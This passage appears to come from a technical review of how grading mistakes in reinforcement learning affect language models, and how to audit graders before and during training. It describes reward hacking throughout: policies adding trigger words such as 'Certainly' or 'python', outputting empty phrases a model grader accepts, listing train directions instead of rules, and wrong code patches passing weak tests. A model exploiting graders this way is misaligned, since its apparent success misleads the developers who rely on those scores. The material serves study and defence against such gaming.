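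They then trained one copy on solutions with right final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on wrong answers did better on two of three benchmarks:

| Training solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 37.3% | 34.2% | 23.4% |
| Wrong final answers | 40.0% | 33.3% | 29.3% |

A model can evidently learn many wrong answers without getting worse at other problems. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, and that practicing on these helped even though the solutions were wrong. Most of the reasoning in those solutions may also have been sound. A wrong answer key in reinforcement learning is worse than training on wrong solutions, because it also makes correct responses less likely.

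The architecture also affects how local memorization is. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models trained repeatedly on the same text. Models with a lookup table that held separate learned entries for short sequences of tokens overfitted sharply each time the text began again. When the researchers stopped training on the predictions that followed 2 percent of the three-token sequences, overfitting on those predictions almost disappeared, but it continued as before for a comparable 2 percent, so the overfitting arose separately in each context.

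The models without a table shared much more. Even where the researchers had switched off direct training, the continuations from the training text gained almost as much probability as elsewhere, and so did valid continuations that the models had never seen. Ordinary language models are more like the models without a table. Their shared parameters make it harder to store each exception separately, which makes memorization harder but also means that memorizing an answer has some effect elsewhere. These experiments used next-word prediction, so they show a possible mechanism but don't measure how far a memorized reward error spreads.

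A mistaken answer is most likely to spread to near copies of the mislabeled problem. If the policy has learned to answer 42 to one problem, it will probably do the same when someone changes a name or reorders a sentence. If the numbers change, it might repeat 42 because it memorized the result, or calculate a new answer because it memorized a faulty method. Testing the policy on variants with changed numbers would help to tell the two apart. Ordinary benchmarks can't, because they contain few near copies of any one training problem.

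### Why the programming runs didn't memorize

In Zhang's MBPP runs, each exercise came up only about three times per run, which may explain why no wrong program took over during 400 steps of training on the same 250 exercises. This estimate comes from the published figures for the Qwen runs with weak tests. About 58.8 percent of programs earned a reward and 50.0 percent passed both sets of tests, so 8.8 percent earned a reward but failed the extended tests. Zhang counted 2,821 such programs, which implies about 32,000 programs in all. Over five runs of 400 steps, that is 16 per step, or two exercises with eight responses each. Each run therefore made about 800 visits to the 250 exercises.

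| Training run | Problems | Visits to each | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, weak tests | 250 | About 3 | No wrong program took over |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 | More than 10 | Mislabeled problems fell behind |
| *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* | MATH training set | 20 | Only training success kept rising after epoch 5 |
| One-example experiments, larger set | 1,209 | Up to 212 | Policy still didn't match every label |
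| One-example experiments, single problem | 1 | 128 per step | Policy matched the label before step 100 |

At 0.1 per visit, three visits would raise a wrong program's share only from 12.5 percent to about 16 percent. The 800-step runs would have had about six visits per exercise if they used the same number of exercises per step, still far below 42. Zhang's experiment is good evidence that a policy doesn't quickly learn a general habit from weak tests, but it isn't much evidence about memorization, because the small number of visits is enough to explain why none occurred.

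Answer length probably matters too. Responses that end in 42 share the same short answer even when their working differs, so rewards from different visits reinforce the same few tokens. A program might be a hundred tokens long, and the policy seldom writes the same one twice, so each reward reinforces a somewhat different text. With enough visits, a flaw that the buggy programs share, such as a neglected case, could still become more likely.

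In the supervised experiments, models memorized solutions far longer than an MBPP program, so length alone doesn't prevent memorization. But those models saw the same text on every visit, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning writes new text each time. To separate the effects of length and repetition, researchers could run the MBPP comparison for fifty visits per exercise and include some exercises that ask only for a program's output, which is often a single number.

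## When separate-looking mistakes share a hidden feature

A policy can learn from grading mistakes in a single pass through the data if the mistakes have something in common. The same behavior then earns undeserved reward on more than one problem, and each reward strengthens it. Such a cluster of mistakes is easy to overlook because auditors usually record mistakes one problem at a time, and the entries may look unrelated.

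### One cause behind many entries

These invented pairs of mistakes look separate in an auditor's record, but each pair has a single cause:

| Common cause | What the record lists | What the mistakes share |
|---|---|---|
| A branch of the grader's code | 20,001 accepted for 20,000; 31,415 accepted for 31,416 | A tolerance that is too wide for large numbers |
| A problem template | A key of 12 instead of 11; a key of 35 instead of 34 | A formula that counts one endpoint too many |
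| An annotator's habit | Two reference queries, on different databases, that return duplicate rows | The annotator never removes duplicates |
| An answer format | Two right answers rejected, one a fraction and one a product | Both end in a period |

The first and last rows match faults that Xin found in real answer checkers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching graders for defects before training starts, and it adds two faults from programming. A grader may run only the visible tests, or accept printed text as evidence that a program works. Either defect would produce wrong verdicts on many tasks.

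A cluster of mistakes can also reach error rates that unrelated mistakes almost never do. In the earlier counting example, miscounting endpoints would spread only if about a third of the counting problems had answer keys that rewarded it. Typing errors would hardly ever all favor the same miscount, but one faulty template could produce half of the counting problems.

### Features of the response and features of the problem

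Some clusters of grading mistakes depend on a feature of the response, such as a phrase, a format or a way of avoiding the work, which the policy can produce on any problem. Others depend on a feature of the problem, such as a template's wording or the size of the answer. The policy can't add that feature to a problem, but it may learn to recognize it and respond differently when it appears.

A policy can gain much more from a grading mistake when it can recognize the problems where the mistake occurs. For example, a certain word might make the grader accept any answer, but only on 5 percent of the problems. If the policy can't tell which problems those are, a wrong answer containing the word earns 0.05 on average. If those problems all come from one recognizable template, the policy can use the word on them and earn 1 every time.

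In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models with a loophole of each kind. In one experiment, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The policy reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so a calculation ending in 115,200 produced a final answer of −115,200. This trick depends only on the response and works on every problem.

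In the other experiment, the researchers hid the correct answer in the question, where it looked like a problem number. The policy learned to copy it, and failed when they replaced it with a wrong number. They also mixed problems that had a loophole with problems that didn't, and the policy learned to exploit the loophole where it existed. A policy can therefore learn to act on a cue in the problem. But the experiment only partly tests grading mistakes, because the hidden answer was correct, so the grader was right to accept it.

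### Trigger words in an arithmetic task

The clearest evidence on response features comes from Egashira and colleagues, who added known errors to an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Each step used 64 problems with four responses to each, and no problem appeared twice. The policy therefore couldn't memorize a grading mistake on one problem, and could benefit only from features that carried over to other problems.

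The researchers then tested each policy on 500 new problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Grader used in training | Qwen, right answers | OLMo, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Rewards 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
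| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the Qwen model scored 20.6 percent with the sampling settings used in training and 53.3 percent with less random sampling. Part of every gain may therefore come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

Rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen policy's score by only 3.4 points, while rewarding a single trigger word destroyed its ability to do the task. A trigger can cause collapse even when few responses contain it at first, because the error rate rises as the policy learns to use it. The initial number of mistakes therefore doesn't explain the difference.

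The two words had different effects because they came with different behavior. With "Certainly", the policy started a mostly sound solution with the word and earned full reward whether or not the answer was right, so training did little to improve it further. The word "python" is harmless in itself, but with it this policy wrote a program and then invented the program's output, which almost never gave the right number.

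The pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depended on what the model tended to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced "python" during training, so it never found the loophole and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader.

Clusters of false negatives also change behavior, usually by teaching the policy to avoid a feature the rejected responses share. When the grader rejected every response it classified as English, the Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, while the OLMo policy added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its responses. In a milder version, the grader rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The Qwen policy learned to avoid the marker and lost almost no accuracy, still reaching 85.2 percent.

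### Which triggers spread

To explain the different outcomes, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage, which measures how well responses containing the trigger would do under a perfect grader:

C(t) = (1 / n) × Σ A*_i

The sum covers the n sampled responses that contain trigger t, and A*_i is the advantage response i would have if the grader made no mistakes. In the earlier group, this advantage was +0.58 for each of the six right responses and −1.73 for each of the two wrong ones. If a phrase appears in two right responses, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears in one right response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is −0.58.

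They tested this with three-word phrases. From 10,240 responses by the untrained OLMo model, they collected phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of responses. They then ran a separate training run for each of 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and about as many with a negative one. In each run, the grader accepted any response containing the chosen phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

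| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that accompanied right answers spread, whether they were common or rarer at the start, and accuracy leveled off. A common phrase that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse. With "reason step by", which comes from the instructions, the policy came to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. A rarer phrase that accompanied wrong answers usually disappeared, and training went almost normally.

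Frequency probably matters because two processes compete. The faulty grader strengthens the phrase whenever a response contains it, while correctly graded responses teach the policy arithmetic, which weakens phrases that go with wrong answers. At the start of training, a group of four responses has about a 42 percent chance of containing "reason step by", compared with 22 percent for "let me verify". The experiment can't show exactly how common a phrase must be for training to reinforce it, because each phrase had only one run and none started below 5 percent, while many real loopholes are probably much rarer.

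A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned undeserved reward 80 percent of the time, learning was much slower, but the policy no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, it didn't exploit the word at all, and training was close to normal. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain this. Let c be the policy's chance of a right answer without the trigger, c_t its chance with the trigger, and w the chance that the trigger makes the grader accept a wrong answer. Using the trigger pays if

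c_t + w × (1 − c_t) > c

If a program with invented output is almost never right, c_t is about 0, and the trigger increases reward only while w is greater than c. With w at 0.5, honest arithmetic brings more reward once the policy gets more than half the problems right. But the policy started at only about 20 percent, so the trigger initially brought more reward and must have spread too slowly to take over before the policy improved. "Certainly" has almost no effect on accuracy, so it increases reward at any w above 0, though by less when w is lower.

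Length was a harder feature to exploit, because a policy can't make a calculation end at an exact length as easily as it can start a response with a chosen word. In one set of runs, the grader accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. In most of these runs, it accepted fewer than 30 percent of wrong answers throughout training, and the mistakes only delayed learning. Wider ranges were easier to hit, as were ranges near 300 tokens, the length that responses approached under correct grading.

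Occasional correct grading didn't reliably remove a learned trigger. Using a perfect grader in every tenth step restored most of the accuracy in runs that would otherwise have leveled off, but in most cases the policy kept using the trigger. It had learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which earned reward from both graders. When the trigger was "python", the perfect grader had to be used in every second step to prevent collapse.

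Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a more general condition for when wrong responses make up a growing share of the responses that earn reward. It can be written as

(s_E − s_C) · (p_C s_C + p_E s_E) > 0

Here p_C is the probability of a correct response, and p_E is the probability of a wrong response that the grader accepts. The vectors s_C and s_E are the average directions of parameter change that would make each kind of response more likely.

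If the accepted errors are unrelated, their directions largely cancel and s_E is short. With s_E at zero, the left side is negative, so right responses gain ground. If the errors share a feature, s_E stays long. When it is also at right angles to s_C, the errors' share grows if

p_E × |s_E|² > p_C × |s_C|²

For example, if 50 percent of responses are right and 5 percent are errors that the grader accepts, s_E has to be about 3.2 times as long as s_C. The condition describes only the policy's current direction, and it assumes that the grader never rejects a right answer.

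### Clusters in graders that people use

Xin found a cluster of grading mistakes caused by a single setting. One of the four answer checkers in the audit treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01 percent of the reference answer, so an answer that is off by one passes once the reference reaches 10,000. The checker accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of 10,000 or more and rejected all those with smaller references. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. At a reference of one million, the same rule would accept any whole number within 100 of the right answer.

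The size of the reference answer depends on the problem, but a policy can often tell from the question that the answer will be large. It might then learn to round, or to take less care over the last digits. A rounded answer earns no more reward than an exact one, so this would help only if the policy often got those digits wrong.

Xin didn't train any models, but Egashira and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with a grader that used the same tolerance, 0.01 percent. Training leveled off, and with wider tolerances it collapsed. However, their task was much more sensitive to the tolerance. On a sum such as 1,043.9201, a tolerance of 0.01 percent allows an error of about 0.1, so it affected nearly every problem.

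Weak programming tests form a less obvious cluster. Each MBPP exercise has its own tests, but many of them reward code that ignores edge cases. Undeserved reward still didn't grow in Zhang's runs, although the pressure toward wrong code was strong on some exercises. Where every accepted program in the initial audit was wrong, only 14.9 percent of groups with mixed rewards contained a correct program, compared with 98.8 percent on exercises with no detected leak.

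A likely reason is that ignoring an edge case saves little work. The program still has to do the main task, and one that also handles the edge case usually earns the same reward. "Certainly" made every wrong answer count as a success, whereas a missing test for an empty list changes the result only for programs that would have failed that test.

Language-model graders can have loopholes as broad as the artificial ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the reward from such a grader during mathematics training with a stronger model's judgments of the same responses. The two diverged, and the stronger model's scores fell steeply toward the end of training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted as an answer. In another experiment, five of ten mathematics training runs collapsed, mostly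 into empty responses. A record of such mistakes would list many different problems, even though the policy gave nearly all of them the same response.

### One strategy with a different answer each time

The responses in a cluster need not share any text. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe several trains and state which ones go east and which go west. The model must find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple grader checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. An answer that just lists the directions, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west", therefore passes even though it contains no rule.

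To detect such lists, the researchers renamed the trains and cars and graded the same answer again. A genuine rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has one of several named cars.

The strategy of listing directions instead of looking for a rule carries over to other puzzles, but each list is useful only for its own puzzle, just as a wrong key of 42 is useful only for its own problem. An auditor who compared the accepted answers might therefore conclude that the mistakes were isolated.

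OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, gave such lists on 368 of 1,000 puzzles. It did so on none of the 250 easiest puzzles and on 184 of the 250 hardest. The larger GPT-5 gave them on only four puzzles. Models that the researchers believed were trained without reinforcement learning with automatic graders never did. This comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI hasn't published its training details and the models differ in other ways.

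A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy's grader checked only the directions, while the other's also required the answer to still hold after renaming. With the simple grader, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed near zero.

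Each grader had only one run, but the difference was large and had an obvious cause. It took half the run to appear, so a shorter experiment would not have shown it. The lists appeared mostly on hard puzzles, where an honest attempt seldom succeeds. This fits the inequality for when using a trigger increases reward, since c is low on those puzzles and a complete list always passes.

### Wrong labels from the model's own errors

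Zhu and Kang's experiments in mathematics are harder to classify. They took wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems in a public training set and used each one as the answer key for its problem. About 16 percent of these supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right, so they removed them, leaving 12,769 problems. They then trained the same model on the wrong keys for three epochs.

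These keys may share the model's own recurring errors. If the model often drops a negative sign or omits a special case, grading against many of the keys will reward those errors.

Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 after training on the wrong keys than after training on correct keys, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The policy may have done worse because it learned its own errors more thoroughly, or just because it lacked useful rewards.

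To help separate the effect of missing information from that of wrong answer keys, Zhu and Kang also rewarded every response that put its final answer in the required box, whether or not the answer was correct. This reward contains no information about mathematics, right or wrong. The policy trained on wrong keys did about as well as the policy rewarded only for boxing on some benchmarks and 1.2 to 5.6 points worse on others. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from missing information, and a smaller part from the wrong keys themselves.

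Other measurements suggest that training on wrong keys did some additional harm. With several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than the untrained model (by up to 6.1 points) and the policy trained only on format. On AIME problems, its responses averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 after training on correct keys. Its average accuracy also peaked around step 200 and then declined.

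The policy's training reward was 149 percent higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a loop in which the model becomes more confident in its existing errors. However, much of that difference would appear even without learning, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. With three passes over the same problems, the policy could also have memorized some of them.

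There is therefore good evidence that the wrong keys made the policy's responses shorter and less varied, but much weaker evidence that they taught specific mathematical errors. To show that they did, researchers would have to classify the errors rewarded in training and check whether the same kinds became more common on new problems. Zhu and Kang didn't report such a comparison.

Their runs with random labels did even worse. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped training after two epochs because performance was collapsing. If the main danger were that the model learns its own errors, random labels should have done less damage, since the model would rarely match them.

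One possible explanation is that the random labels shared a feature. Zhu and Kang give the example of drawing each label from the whole numbers between 1 and 1,000. If every label were drawn this way, a policy could never earn a reward for a fraction or an algebraic expression, even a correct one. Guessing a number in that range would be rewarded as often as calculating one. In two epochs of about 12,800 problems, with 16 responses to each, such guesses would earn at most about 400 rewards. Each reward would reinforce giving a whole-number answer, whatever reasoning came before it.

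Alternatively, the labels may have had no important feature in common, and a few hundred arbitrary rewards may have damaged the policy because there were no correct ones to outweigh them. Common optimizers rescale small gradients, which could give rare rewards more influence than their number suggests. If this explanation is right, the claim about isolated mistakes applies only to training sets with mostly correct labels. Randomly shuffling the correct answers among the problems would help distinguish between the explanations, because it would make nearly every label wrong but keep the usual mix of formats.

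Zhu and Kang also tested errors made by people. They trained five large models for ten epochs on the 600 BIRD questions they had checked, once with the original reference queries and once with the corrected ones. Models trained on the original queries were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate. Annotators may well repeat the same misreading across questions, but Zhu and Kang didn't train on different kinds of error separately. The loss could therefore come from repeated misreadings, from memorizing particular queries, or from having only 228 correct examples.

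### When a cluster becomes a behavior

The policy has to produce the rewarded feature at least occasionally before training can strengthen it. The feature then has to earn more than an honest attempt would, over enough problems to matter. If a trigger always works on a share s of the problems and the policy can't tell which they are, w in the earlier inequality is replaced by s:

c_t + s × (1 − c_t) > c

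If a policy gets 60 percent of its answers right and a loophole covers 5 percent of the problems, using the trigger raises the average reward only if it lowers the policy's accuracy by less than about 2 points. A harmless phrase could spread under these conditions, but an elaborate way of avoiding the work couldn't. The limit is looser on hard problems. If the policy is right only 4 percent of the time, using the trigger raises the average reward even if the triggered responses are never right.

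No experiment described here has tested how small that share can be. The triggers in the arithmetic task worked on every problem, and so did the lists of trains. Real graders may have dozens of loopholes, each covering a few percent of the problems. The inequality suggests that triggers for these loopholes won't spread if they otherwise reduce reward, but that assumes the policy uses a trigger everywhere or not at all.

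Problem features make that assumption doubtful, and their effect is the most important gap in the evidence. If a policy recognizes the affected problems, s is 1 on those problems, however rare they are overall. Gupta and Joshi place errors that a policy can't trigger among the less dangerous kinds, based mainly on weak MBPP tests and on wrong answer keys from a model's own mistakes. The researchers didn't tie either kind of error to a visible feature of the question, so their conclusion may not apply to a faulty template whose problems all begin with the same words.

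Related work suggests that policies can learn such signs. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier attacks on training from human preferences steered the model's behavior by corrupting as little as 1 to 5 percent of the data, in one case through the word "SUDO" in a prompt. Those attackers chose their signals deliberately, and the models learned from preference data rather than answer keys. The experiment by Wang and colleagues used automatic grading, but its hidden answers were correct.

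Researchers could test this directly by choosing an ordinary word that appears in 5 percent of the questions, adding 1 to the answer key for each of those questions, and training for a single epoch. They would then give the policy new questions with and without the word. If it added 1 only when the word appeared, it would have learned a behavior from wrong keys that were all different. To learn this, the policy would first have to produce some answers that were too high by 1, so the test should use problems on which that mistake is already common.

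## How to tell an isolated mistake from part of a cluster

An auditor who finds a wrong response that earned a reward can't tell from the training record alone whether the mistake is isolated. Moya and colleagues prove that without outside information about correctness, it's impossible even to tell whether the grader has accepted any wrong responses, because the prompts, responses and rewards would look the same if every accepted response were right. The auditor therefore needs a second judgment of correctness, such as one from a stricter grader or a person who works out the answer.

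### Regrading the starting model's responses

The easiest test is done before training. An auditor samples perhaps 16 responses per problem from the starting model, grades them with both the training grader and a stricter one, and lists the responses whose grades differ. In the MBPP audit, such a list predicted which exercises would give undeserved reward.

The auditor then sorts the disagreements separately by the branch of the grader's code that produced the verdict, the problem's source, its template and the answer format. Suppose there are disagreements on 40 of 1,000 problems, which are divided equally among 20 templates. If the mistakes were unrelated, each template would have about two. A template with 12 almost certainly has a fault of its own. A template with five is only weak evidence of a fault, because about one template in 20 would reach five by chance.

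Average error rates can hide a cluster. In Xin's audit, one checker accepted off-by-one answers only when the numbers were large. Its overall acceptance rate for off-by-one answers was 16 percent, and that average doesn't reveal the threshold. An auditor also needs to count crashes separately from rejections. The same checker crashed without a verdict on 12.7 percent of correct answers in rewritten form and accepted all the rest. An auditor who recorded those crashes as rejections would look for an overly strict rule when the fault was in the parser.

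This test misses mistakes that the starting model rarely makes. On one MBPP exercise, only four sampled programs passed the original tests and none was wrong, but Zhang calculates that the true share of wrong programs could have been as high as 60 percent. Programs written during training exposed weak tests on 74 exercises that had looked clean. The stricter grader can also be wrong, so someone has to read at least a sample of the disagreements.

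### Fuzzing the grader

Fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to find its faults, can test a grader on mistakes that the starting model seldom makes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls (structured requests to other software), then gave each faulty grader and a stricter version the same generated responses. The stricter versions accepted no wrong responses, while the faulty graders accepted 83 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of the wrong tool calls and 56 percent of the wrong programs.

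Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time, which showed how many mistakes shared a cause. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong responses accepted from 83 to 23 percent. Rejecting contradictory final answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought it to zero. In programming, ignoring printed output cut the share from 55 to 26 percent, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

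In the same study, a widely used checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten were of the same kind, with the right number in the text but not marked as the final answer. Accepting them is a mistake only if the task requires a marked final answer. A stricter checker rejected all 60 but could read only 76 percent of the responses, while math-verify could read 90 percent. A third tool rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

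A simple search found a response that fooled the faulty arithmetic and tool-call graders within four attempts in every trial. However, Ray planted the faults, supplied the search templates and trained no language models. The study shows how quickly a search can find a broad flaw, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are in real graders. This kind of search can also find only the kinds of mistake that its templates can trigger.

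### The transfer test

The transfer test checks whether a mistake is confined to one problem. The auditor identifies the feature that seems to have caused the undeserved reward, adds it to wrong responses to other problems, and grades them again. The transfer rate is the share of these responses that the grader accepts. The auditor should also grade the same wrong responses without the feature, because some problems may have checks that accept almost anything.

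The result depends on choosing the right feature to test. Suppose a counting problem has the answer 41, but the answer key says 42. If the auditor suspects the number 42 and submits it to other problems with different answers, the grader will probably reject it every time, and the mistake will look isolated. If the auditor suspects that the key is one too high, the test is to add 1 to the right answers to other counting problems and submit those. If a faulty template caused the mistake, the grader would accept these wrong answers too, showing that the mistake is part of a cluster.

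Some features are strategies rather than pieces of text. In the train puzzles, the auditor would need to write a new list of directions for each puzzle, because a list copied from another puzzle would fail. When the grader has rejected a correct response, the auditor adds the suspected feature to other correct responses instead. For example, adding a period to 60 correct answers would quickly expose the punctuation fault that Xin found.

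If the true transfer rate is r, the chance of no success on n randomly chosen problems is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95 percent confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Problems tested without a success | Upper bound on the transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Sixty failures therefore rule out a general loophole but not a partial one. In a set of 10,000 problems, a rate just under 5 percent could mean nearly 500 exploitable problems. These can matter if the trigger is as easy to use as a harmless phrase, or if the policy learns to recognize the affected problems.

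The bound applies only to the kind of problems the auditor sampled. If a feature works only in a template that supplies 2 percent of the data, a random sample of 60 problems has a 30 percent chance of including none from that template. It is better to test 60 problems from the suspected template or source and another 60 from the whole set.

The sample should also cover 60 different problems. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors on responses to the same problem, although differences in problem difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 64 responses spread over eight problems provide only about as much information as 14 independent responses.

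### From transfer to risk

A high transfer rate is harmless if the policy never produces the feature. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two quantities in a score they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the feature × acceptance rate

Researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they submitted each one as the answer to 471 math problems and recorded how often a language-model grader accepted it. They also measured how often the starting policy produced each one.

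A small Qwen policy learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread had the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of them and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. Patterns earned between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold. The policy exploited the grader only on hard problems, so a transfer test should include hard problems.

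No pattern in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step. At 256 responses per step, a feature with a 5 percent transfer rate would have to appear in 15 percent of responses to reach that level. Few features are that common, but an opening phrase might be. But the figure isn't a safe limit for other training runs. In three further runs, a pattern that started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 later replaced the first pattern because the grader accepted it more often.

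The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers taught it to produce them before reinforcement learning began. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which loophole a policy finds first than about whether it will find one.

### Reading the trend during training

Once training starts, the most useful measure is the share of rewarded responses that are wrong. The developer regularly regrades a random sample of rewarded responses with the stricter grader, calculates this share for each problem and each suspected cluster, and compares it with the starting model's share on the same problems. The number of undeserved rewards is less useful, since it can rise just because the policy passes more often.

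| Change in the share | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The grader accepts mistakes the model already made | Look at small clusters separately |
| Rises on one problem | The policy is memorizing a mistaken answer | Test variants with changed numbers |
| Rises on many problems | The policy has learned a shared feature | Compare the wrong responses and run a transfer test |

A small cluster can grow with little effect on the overall share of rewarded responses that are wrong. If a cluster supplies 2 percent of all rewarded responses and its wrong share rises from 10 to 60 percent, the overall share rises by only 1 point. A flat overall share early in training is also weak evidence that mistakes are isolated, since exploitation can start late, as it did with the train puzzles.

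A rise in the share of rewarded responses that are wrong is often noise when it appears on only one problem. If the true share is 15 percent, the share measured from 14 rewarded responses will fall between 0 and 29 percent about 95 percent of the time. The share can also rise because right responses have become rarer, so the developer should check the counts of both right and wrong responses. If the rise persists over several visits to the problem and the wrong responses converge on one answer, memorization is the likely cause.

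A rise in the share across many problems is the most worrying pattern, but a change in the mix of problems can look the same. If training drops easy problems once the policy has mastered them, problems with weak tests make up more of the remaining set. Measuring the share on a fixed set of problems avoids this.

How often a policy exploits a loophole at the start of training doesn't predict when exploitation will take over, so an audit before training can't replace monitoring during it. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. Some policies that exploited a loophole more often at first took longer to exploit it in half their responses. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem all changed the timing. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model predicted the typical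 timing for a larger one with an error of about 11 percent, but it needs earlier runs with the same loopholes.

Strict grading may be impractical to use on every response. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the groups with the fewest passing responses first, because an undeserved reward has the largest advantage there. The policies they started with already cheated in about a quarter of their responses to programming problems. Checking up to a third of the passing responses in this order nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps. Checking randomly chosen groups at the same rate left the cheating rate at 36 to 52 percent.

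The method also depended on penalizing caught responses more than ordinary failures. Without the extra penalty, choosing groups with few passes worked no better than choosing at random. Groups with few passes are also a biased sample for tracking the overall trend. Early in training, 55 to 63 percent of the checks in them found cheating, compared with 44 to 46 percent in random groups. A developer who wants to measure cheating as well as correct it needs a separate random sample.

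### A held-out set with its own grader

A held-out set, which contains problems the policy never trains on, needs a grader that doesn't share the training grader's faults. Otherwise, a learned loophole will look like progress there too. It is best to apply both graders and track how often they disagree.

You can miss a learned behavior if you measure only accuracy. In Li and colleagues' programming runs, policies trained with random checks cheated in 49 to 62 percent of their responses to held-out problems, compared with at most 0.3 percent for policies trained with targeted checks. The difference in accuracy was too small to detect.

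The set should include other problems from suspected templates, as well as near copies of problems the policy may have memorized. Even then, it can't reveal a wrong rule about an obscure formula if none of its problems use that formula.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the policy's responses at the start and end of training. A grader may get worse as the policy improves. In one study they describe, a model that checked answers without a reference caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

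### When a repair adds new mistakes

Rajan audited programming tasks by asking a language model to write wrong patches that would pass the existing tests. It succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects, and on 4 of 16 from another collection, R2E-Gym. A more persistent attacker might have succeeded on more. The audit shows that wrong patches can pass, but not that a policy would write them. Rajan also found indirect evidence that models do write them. On average, 134 published systems scored 14 points higher on the 14 SWE-bench tasks with weak tests than on other tasks of similar difficulty. All 49 tasks came from two projects, so some other feature of those 14 tasks could explain part of the gap.

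Rajan then had a language model write extra tests to block the wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9 percent) rejected the reference solution. One test required a function that converts characters into HTML codes to do the reverse. A second language model had approved the repairs for 10 of 11 tasks without running them. Discarding every test that failed on the reference solution left three repaired tasks, and letting the model try again raised the number to nine.

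Running a new test on the reference solution takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but a test that passes this check may still reject other correct solutions. It should also be run on several correct solutions written by different people or models, and on the wrong patch it is meant to block. Rajan's procedure relied on a language model's judgment for that last check, so nine may be too high.

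A test that rejects every correct solution usually just makes that problem useless for training. The risk is greater if one model writes hundreds of replacement tests and repeats the same misunderstanding in them. Those mistakes would form a new cluster that the policy could learn from, so the auditor should repeat the sorting and transfer tests on the repaired grader.

### What to fix first

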